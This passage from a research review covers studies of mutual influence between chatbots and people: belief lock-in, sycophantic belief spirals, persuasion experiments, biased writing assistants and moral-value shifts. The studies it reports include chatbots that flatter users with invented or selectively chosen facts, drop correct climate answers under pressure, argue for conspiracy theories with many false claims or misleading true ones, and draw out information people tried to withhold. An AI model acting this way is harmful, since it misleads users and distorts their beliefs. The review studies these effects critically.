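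They assume that the developer knows exactly how each action would change the person. That is unrealistic, but it strengthens their case, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. A weaker point is the "do nothing" baseline, which they use to define influence and which several of the rules need. The baseline is clear enough when a man sees one advertisement, but if a woman has confided in a chatbot since she was fifteen, it is hard to say who she would have been without it. The examples also prove that a rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice.

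*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats influence on preferences as the main subject of alignment, to be measured and governed over time. It leaves open the choice that the eight rules were meant to settle.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when many people consult one model that also learns from them. They suggest that this feedback loop reduces the diversity of beliefs and may fix a whole population on a false belief.

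In one mathematical model, several people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI system their current belief. The system pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count their own opinion twice, report it with more confidence, and count it again in the next round.

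With *N* − 1 people and one AI system, the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives each person (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives the system (λ₂). If

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

then everyone becomes certain of a wrong number. At or below 1, everyone converges on the truth. The product is the factor by which old confidence grows on its way from the people to the system and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 4. New measurements add to confidence at a steady rate, so they cannot keep up with something that quadruples on every round trip, and the errors of the first few rounds decide the result. The toy model has the same kind of threshold, although here the loop amplifies confidence.

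Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 people, weights above 0.1 are enough to meet it. This assumes that the weight the system gives each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If the system averaged its users, each would get a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and their result depends most on the assumption that it does not. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that a model does not learn from people, would work against lock-in.

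They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played both the authority and the 100 people who consulted it, whose opinions were taken from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people had no source of new evidence, so the simulation lacked the correction that *c* stands for in the toy model.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a set of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They analysed 837,989 conversations from about a year and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. For ideas about morality, politics or religion, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When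 the researchers followed heavy users individually, the decline on their main measure was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). A new version can also change what people use a chatbot for without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, but it is a reason to run the experiment they propose, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot replies for a randomly chosen group.

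### Bayesian models of belief spirals

Two models from 2026 again involve one person and one chatbot. Both assume that the person is Bayesian, meaning that they use the rules of probability to update their beliefs on new evidence. If such a person can still end up with false beliefs, careless thinking cannot fully explain the delusional beliefs that some heavy users have reported.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. The user states a guess about how something works, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the guess were right. The user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world and becomes more confident in the guess. Averaged over many users, the probability assigned to each belief does not change, because the examples depend only on the guess and carry no information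 about the truth. If every user initially gives the truth a 30% chance, about 30% of users end up certain of the truth and 70% certain of something else.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and received another sequence from a chatbot. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences.

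A chatbot told to pick confirming examples gave results close to the ordinary one, as the theory predicts. When the chatbot was told to praise participants but not told which sequences to show, 11.8% of them discovered the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than the praise. One prediction had weaker support, because although examples chosen to contradict the guess led to more discoveries than confirming ones (14.1% against 8.4%), the difference could easily be chance. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of the others. The puzzle also differs from the woman's situation, since participants had little at stake and she has known her brother all her life.

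Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled the conversation round by round. The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current belief suggests.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
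3. With probability π the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the stated opinion, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 towards either the true or the false answer, so a lead of 12 replies for the false answer makes the user 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues counted this as a catastrophic spiral and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of the users spiralled when every reply was. A user who happens to lean towards the false answer early on gets support for it and so states it more often, even though the chatbot is not set up to promote any particular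 belief.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, but one that can choose between two facts has at least one misleading fact available in 64% of rounds. Spirals also became much rarer when the user was warned and so inferred both the answer and how sycophantic the chatbot was, though for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery was so obvious that the user disregarded the chatbot. When the user was warned, a chatbot restricted to true facts caused more spirals than one that could make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

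Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as the upper limit of how well people could resist spiraling. This is too strong, since a stubborn person who ignores chatbots altogether would never spiral. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot. A friend, a doctor or a newspaper would supply facts that the chatbot had not selected, and even a few of these might change the outcome. The model is therefore most relevant to people who have stopped consulting anyone else, and it does not explain how they came to stop.

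### Tests with simulated users

Researchers use simulated users to test how a particular chatbot behaves over several turns, which formal models cannot show because the people in them do not write messages. They give one language model a persona and a goal, let it talk to the chatbot, and score the conversation. Then they change one feature, such as an instruction to flatter, and run the same personas again.

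In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built 3,309 personas, each from one respondent's answers to a large American survey. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, played each persona. A second copy of the model first found out what the persona cared about, then tried to make one of its beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. In control conversations, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns the persona filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers kept out of the conversation so it would not affect later replies. Beliefs became more extreme in the radicalizing conversations than in the controls, and the effect was stronger for beliefs the persona already cared deeply about.

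A test like this is cheap and easy to repeat. Researchers can compare eight tactics on thousands of personas, or check every new version of a chatbot before release. They can also study things they could not ethically try on people, such as radicalisation. Longer conversations reveal behaviour that does not appear in response to a single prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on interaction harms, cite evidence that some chatbots express human-like desires only after several turns.

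The simulated user is the weak part of the method because it is itself a language model and, like other chatbots, tends to agree. Seckin and colleagues considered this problem and showed that related beliefs shifted along with the targeted one, while an unrelated belief stayed fairly stable. That makes random drift unlikely, but a model that goes along with the theme of a conversation would produce the same pattern. The personas' willingness to go to war also rose when the conversation promoted trivial beliefs, from a list that included "A rainy day is more productive than a sunny one", which is a reason not to treat the personas as people. Seckin and colleagues draw their conclusions about AI agents, and the result matters for agents that act on someone's behalf even if it doesn't apply to people.

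The choice of language model can also change a simulation's results. In the lock-in simulation, how often the simulated people retreated to hedged, moderate views depended on which model played them. A researcher who used only one model might mistake its tendencies for the way groups of people behave.

Researchers need to check both that simulated users write enough like real ones to draw out the chatbot's usual behaviour and that the behaviour they score affects real people. Ibrahim and colleagues count a test with simulated users as a proper interactive evaluation only if it includes the second check. Passing that check supports using the behaviour as a warning sign, but it does not show that simulated users answer questionnaires as real people would. A link between the behaviour and its effect on people, found with one chatbot and one group of users, also may not hold for others.

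Mitchell and colleagues list simulation as one of three ways to study long-term use, along with controlled trials and field studies. They also regard programs that infer a person's state of mind from text as weak, context-specific approximations. These inferences are even weaker when the text comes from a simulated user.

A simulated user can help to estimate *k* in the toy model, because the chatbot's replies are real and researchers can measure how far they exaggerate what the simulated user said. Researchers have to measure the other two quantities, *a* and *c*, in people, because they describe a person. How far the woman moves toward the chatbot (*a*) depends on her history with her brother, and how much outside evidence corrects her (*c*) depends on whom she sees between conversations.

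## Laboratory experiments that measure both the person and the system

One chain of experiments gives rough values for all three quantities in the toy model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, collected judgements from people, trained an algorithm on them, and then had new people work with the algorithm. They tested 1,401 people across all their experiments. The systems they used were an image-recognition network, three fixed rules and an image generator. None was a chatbot, so the results apply to conversation only by analogy.

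### From people to an algorithm and back to people

In the first stage, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces. Each group appeared for half a second, and participants said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, when they answered "more sad" 57% of the time. The rate fell to 52% afterwards.

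The researchers then trained the network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65% of them as more sad, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

The amplification came from noise in the human answers. Participants were right only 63% of the time, and when the faces are a poor guide to participants' answers, a network can raise its score by favoring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial answers. A network trained on correct answers with a 3-point tilt toward "sad" developed a 3-point bias, while one trained on random answers with the same tilt answered "more sad" every time. This was the best strategy for random answers, because always answering "sad" matches 53 in 100, while imitating the 53-to-47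 split matches only about 50.

In the third stage, 50 new people did the task alone for 150 trials and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their answers before seeing the network's also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, which closed about three quarters of the gap between their starting rate and the network's.

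In the toy model, this makes *k* about 5 and *a* about 0.75, if the whole session counts as one round. The bias would then grow for any value of *c*, because the threshold *a*(*k* − 1) is 3 and *c*, the share of an error that people correct, cannot exceed 1. These values would not hold for long, though, because *k* has to fall as the network gets closer to answering "more sad" every time. With precise human answers, *k* would have been about 1 from the start. People working alone lost most of their bias after the first block, so *c* may be large when no biased system is involved.

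### The same chain with people in place of the network

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure without a machine. Fifty people saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then worked with those answers and showed no sign of learning a bias.

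The network was more biased than the human source, and participants knew which one they were dealing with. To separate the effects of these two differences between the chains, the researchers ran two more groups of 50 with false labels for the source.

| Actual source | Label participants saw | How often they switched when it disagreed | "More sad" in their own first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
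| Network | Another person | 17% | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change (average 51.5%) |

The label had most influence on whether people changed their answers immediately, but both the label and the actual source affected what they learned over time. Participants who saw human answers labelled as AI ended up at 54.6%, almost the same rate as in the answers they had seen, while those who saw the same answers correctly labelled did not pick up the bias. Deferring to a machine is reasonable if machines are usually better at the task, and Glickman and Sharot accept that their participants may have been rational. People nearly always know that a chatbot is a machine, so they may defer to it in the same way even when it is wrong.

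### Accurate systems, and what people notice

A second task tested whether people also learn from an accurate system. 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked in turn with three fixed rules: one that was always correct, one that was about 25 percentage points too high, and one that was correct on average but erratic. Participants had to decide how much weight to give the rule's answer before they saw it, so they could not simply copy it.

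Working with a system can make people's own judgments better or worse, depending on the system. After people worked with the rule that overestimated, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. After they worked with the correct rule, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which 50 people worked with a single rule for five blocks. The bias reached 5.0 points in one experiment, and the average error fell by 3.6 points in the other.

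Participants said the correct rule had influenced them more than the biased one, but on two measures the influence was equal. If the same is true of chatbots, asking users whether a chatbot has changed their views will miss some of its influence, particularly when they have a low opinion of the chatbot.

The third experiment used a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated images and in 38% after brief exposure to them. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. This experiment tested only the generator's influence on people, since nobody trained the generator on the participants'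 choices.

Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long such a bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) had already tested what happens when people stop using the AI, with a simulated medical task that they could do well without help. In three experiments, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same mistake as the AI after its help ended, including on new cases. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), found that such a warning reduces the effect.

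### When both sides of a conversation can move

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, used an actual chatbot and measured both the person and the chatbot in the same conversation. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. A second group debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers instructed to take the opposite side. A third group debated with a version personalised with the participant's age, occupation, self-description and general opinions.

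People rated their agreement before and after the debate. To get a comparable figure for the chatbot, the researchers gave the model the transcript afterward and asked it for a rating, a confidence score and a written argument. Human annotators and a second model checked a sample of the arguments to see whether the stance was clear. The researchers didn't ask the chatbot for its starting position because they had set it themselves.

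On a five-point scale, people who debated with the standard chatbot changed their rating by an average of 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 in the control group. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. The chatbot's rating changed by 1.19 points. The gap between the person's rating and the chatbot's fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, and in most pairs the chatbot accounted for more of the change.

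Jiang and colleagues analysed groups of only 82 to 84 members, so they could easily have missed a small effect on people. The uncertainty around the 0.12 points ranges from about −0.2 to +0.5, and the upper end would be an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The measure also does not distinguish a move toward the chatbot's position from a move away from it.

Both numbers were larger with personalisation, but the evidence that it made a difference is weak. The effect on people rose from 0.12 to 0.18 points, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The chatbot's average shift rose from 1.19 to 1.48 points. Judging by the published averages and spreads, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Six people swapped sides with the personalised chatbot and one with the standard version, but the person moved more than the chatbot in slightly fewer pairs with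 personalisation (20 against 23). The personalised chatbot had also received the participant's opening rating and written argument on the debate topic, so it had a description of the view it could move toward, which is more than most people would understand by personalisation.

Jiang and colleagues also had a model label each message by its persuasive strategy and mark whether the other side's position shifted in the next reply. The chatbot's position shifted after 40% of messages with a personal story, 41% of those with a logical argument and 40% of those with an emotional appeal. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that exchanges with participants' personal stories were the most likely to trigger a shift. A human check found that the strategy labels were about 73% accurate, which is too low to rank strategies one percentage point apart. For both people and chatbots,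 shifts became rarer as the conversation went on.

### Why a changed rating is not a changed belief

When a person's rating changes, there is some reason to think the person will still hold the new view tomorrow. The change in the chatbot's rating depends on the transcript, since a conversation does not change a model's weights. If the researchers removed the transcript and asked again, the change would disappear.

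The participants may also have influenced the chatbot less than its movement suggests. GPT-4o was playing a role, and it might have drifted from that role over ten minutes no matter whom it was arguing with. It started so far from the participant's position that almost any drift would have brought the two closer, and on average it ended near the middle of the scale, not on the participant's side. A control group could separate drift from influence if, for example, people asked the chatbot neutral questions for the same length of time. The control group in this study read a fixed text, so the chatbot's change there was zero by design.

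The shift still matters to someone who wants to test an opinion against a firm opponent, because the chatbot's opposition weakens every few messages and the person may not notice how much. Participants with the standard chatbot reported that the gap between the two sides had narrowed by about 29% of the length of the scale, while the gap between the ratings had narrowed by about 44%. They may take the chatbot's shift as a sign that their argument was good.

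### Models that abandon correct answers

Conceding a point on a question such as GPS tracking can be a sensible response to a good argument. Researchers can identify it as an error only where the facts are settled. UNESCO and University College London used climate science for this purpose in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers took correct answers from 15 models and challenged them in stages, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026).

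Every model gave way, and some even endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure covers only the answers that changed, so it doesn't show what share of their correct answers the models dropped. A model that changed five answers out of a hundred, four of them at the first objection, would fit it.

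The pattern is still worrying, because a bare objection gives a model less reason to change its answer than any of the later challenges. But it does not show that disagreement works better than false evidence. The mildest challenge always came first, and answers that the model changed immediately never reached the later stages. To compare the tactics, researchers would have to assign each answer to one of them at random.

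The test also included challenges only to correct answers, so any change had to be for the worse. A model that reversed itself whenever someone objected would do badly here, but it would also correct its mistakes whenever the user was right. A fuller test would include justified objections to wrong answers and score how well the model distinguishes them from unjustified ones. The worst result would be a model that responds to the tone of an objection and ignores its content.

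These tests resemble those with simulated users, since researchers write the objections in advance and no real person's beliefs are involved. Real users object less systematically. The woman who quarrelled with her brother might never say "I think that's wrong", and might instead repeat her account with more feeling. The tests don't measure how often people press a chatbot on a fact, or whether they believe the answer they get by pressing it.

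### People who know they are training an AI

In the faces experiment, the first group's answers became training data, but training the network did not change their task. Outside the laboratory, people may know or suspect that a developer is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) examined whether that knowledge changes how people behave.

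Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so refusing a low offer shows how much a person will give up to reject unfairness. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and some learned that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

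According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer counted as training.

People may accept this loss for at least two reasons. They may want AI systems to treat everyone fairly, or they may expect to face the trained AI themselves and want better offers from it. An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, therefore also looked at people who would not benefit from the training. The team's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three experiments on whether people adjust their behaviour intuitively, because of social norms,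 or deliberately, for their own gain. That people kept refusing low offers after training ended would fit habit better than calculation, since refusing no longer taught the AI anything.

This means developers can't assume that training data show what people would do anyway. Performative prediction allows for data that depend on the deployed model, but here the data also depend on what people believe the data will be used for. The woman might approve a chatbot's reply because it comforted her. If she thought her approval would help train the next version, she might approve a more even-handed reply instead. The ultimatum game suggests such a difference is possible, although refusing an offer costs real money and rating a reply costs her nothing.

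### What one-way designs miss

Most persuasion experiments measure only the person. If Jiang and colleagues had done so, they would have reported that ten minutes of debate made no detectable difference, and readers might have concluded that people are hard to persuade. But they also measured the chatbot, and it kept conceding, which may partly explain why people barely changed their views. A chatbot instructed to persuade might hold its position better, but researchers would have to measure the chatbot as well as the person to find out.

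Measuring only the system can also mislead. A standard test of Glickman and Sharot's network would have found its 15-point bias, but only the third stage showed that people learn that bias. A developer who had seen only the test might have expected users to notice the bias and discount it. The human chain showed that bias does not always grow when judgements pass from one group to the next.

None of these experiments captured the full feedback loop between people and AI. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on one group's answers and tested its effect on different people, but didn't train a second network on those people's answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the person and the system influenced each other within each conversation, but the loop ended when the conversation did. The tasks were also far from ordinary use. People have no long-standing stake in whether 12 faces look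 sad on average, and those who care about a subject may resist a machine more strongly, or rely on it more.

A fuller experiment would pass a chatbot through several generations. One group would talk to an open model and rate its replies, the researchers would retrain the model on those ratings, and a new group would talk to the retrained model. A parallel chain would keep the original model throughout, so that researchers would not mistake differences between the groups for an effect of training. The main obstacle is the number of participants. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations usually takes about 400 people per group, so five generations in two chains would need some 4,000. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but only about a twentieth of the number in the persuasion study led by Hackenburg.

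## Persuasion experiments, from paid conversations to everyday use

Most of the evidence on chatbots and persuasion comes from survey experiments. Paid participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation. Researchers assign people to the groups at random and compare the final ratings.

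A survey experiment measures how a persuasive conversation with an AI affects the people who have it, but not how often people would have one without being paid. In a field experiment reported in November 2026, eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary use had about a tenth as much effect on people's opinions as one assigned conversation.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or about nine minutes. In the average condition, the conversation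 moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
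|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply by its predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This resembles learning from human feedback, except that the second model predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older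 GPT-4o, so a company that restricts its own model cannot prevent others from building a persuasive one.

Personalisation had the smallest effect, although many people fear it most. None of the three forms tested added more than one point.

Of the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's personal experience. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They conclude that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. This is plausible, but they did not randomise the number of claims, and their estimate of the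 correlation between claims and persuasion across the strategies was very imprecise, with a range from 0.05 to 0.99.

The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. A model with web search checked the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, perhaps because the model ran out of good evidence.

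The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. True facts usually exist on both sides of a political issue, so a chatbot may gain little by lying. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

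Chatbots can also outdo skilled people at this task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The conversations were in writing, so the debaters could not use voice or presence, and the AI could produce a paragraph of statistics in seconds.

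### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a study in *Science* in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The result was encouraging because many people had assumed that believers do not respond to evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) adapts the method to breaking news, using the July 2024 shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania. The shooting happened after the model's training had ended, so the researchers gave the model a summary of facts that several major outlets had confirmed and a list of the unfounded claims circulating on the left and the right.

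The same method might work in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The chatbot was allowed to lie in three of the four experiments. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false.

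In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour before talking to the standard GPT-4o, and 99% sure afterwards.

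These effects are very large in standard deviations, at more than 1 in each direction, partly because the researchers chose participants who were unsure at the start. Their first ratings therefore varied little, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The same 13.6-point effect would be much smaller in standard deviations if the sample had included firm believers and firm sceptics.

The models differed greatly in what they were willing to do.

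| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief (points out of 100) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

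OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two thirds. In some conversations the model listed true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it argued for the theory, the instruction made it less persuasive, but the instruction barely changed how well conversations against conspiracy theories worked. So lying appears to help a chatbot promote a false theory, though it did not help with political opinions. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions were, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this use.

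Banning false statements is not enough, however. The truthful version still raised belief by 4.6 points, and Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations of belief spirals, a chatbot that could report only facts also misled some users.

Other findings suggest that the truth has an advantage. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of participants in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the beginning, and the person who had become 99% sure of the chemical spraying dropped to 10%. But the correction came immediately and addressed each participant's own conversation.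 Someone who had talked to a dishonest chatbot at home would be unlikely to get such a correction.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok increased the share by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they half believe. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

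People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. But in compliant conversations across all four experiments, the chatbot got slightly better ratings when it argued against the theory.

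### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence someone who never asks for an opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

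Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study of 2,582 people that covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. If a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

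The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the ones it presents. A writer who rejects a sentence about the Eighth Amendment has still thought about the amendment, perhaps instead of recalling an argument of their own. Consistent with this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the same suggestions had less influence when shown as static text than as completions.

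Warning people that the assistant was biased did not help, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Warnings seem to work better with chatbots that argue openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had come to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations under the stronger of two treatments. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. People may find it harder to discount an argument because of its source once they have written it into their own essay.

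### Moral judgements and secrets

Political opinions on unfamiliar issues may be easy to change, so *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgements, which should be more stable. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a chatbot that talked about other things.

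The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had first rated an act above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if the first rating was below 5. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had usable data here. Average ratings of the other scenarios hardly changed.

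This design makes regression to the mean likely. An unusually low rating is partly due to chance, so the next rating of the same act will tend to be higher whatever happens in between. Unusually high ratings tend to drop for the same reason. The chatbot always argued in the direction ratings would drift anyway. The comparison scenarios only partly control for this, because their average rating started near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for their results. A cleaner design would randomly choose the direction the chatbot argues in each scenario.

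Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. The study is better evidence that a shift can last for two weeks than that it grows. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the chatbot's aim because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't establish it, since a person can like a chatbot and still realise that it is arguing for something. Participants' desire to see the offenders punished changed little and inconsistently, so the chatbot may have affected how they used a rating scale more than what they would do about a bad manager.

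The AI Security Institute has also tested whether chatbots can get information out of people. About 16,000 people played its deception games, in which they had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if that partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than people at getting the information. Players expect trickery and lose little if they are fooled, so the result may not carry over to someone protecting a bank password.

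### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

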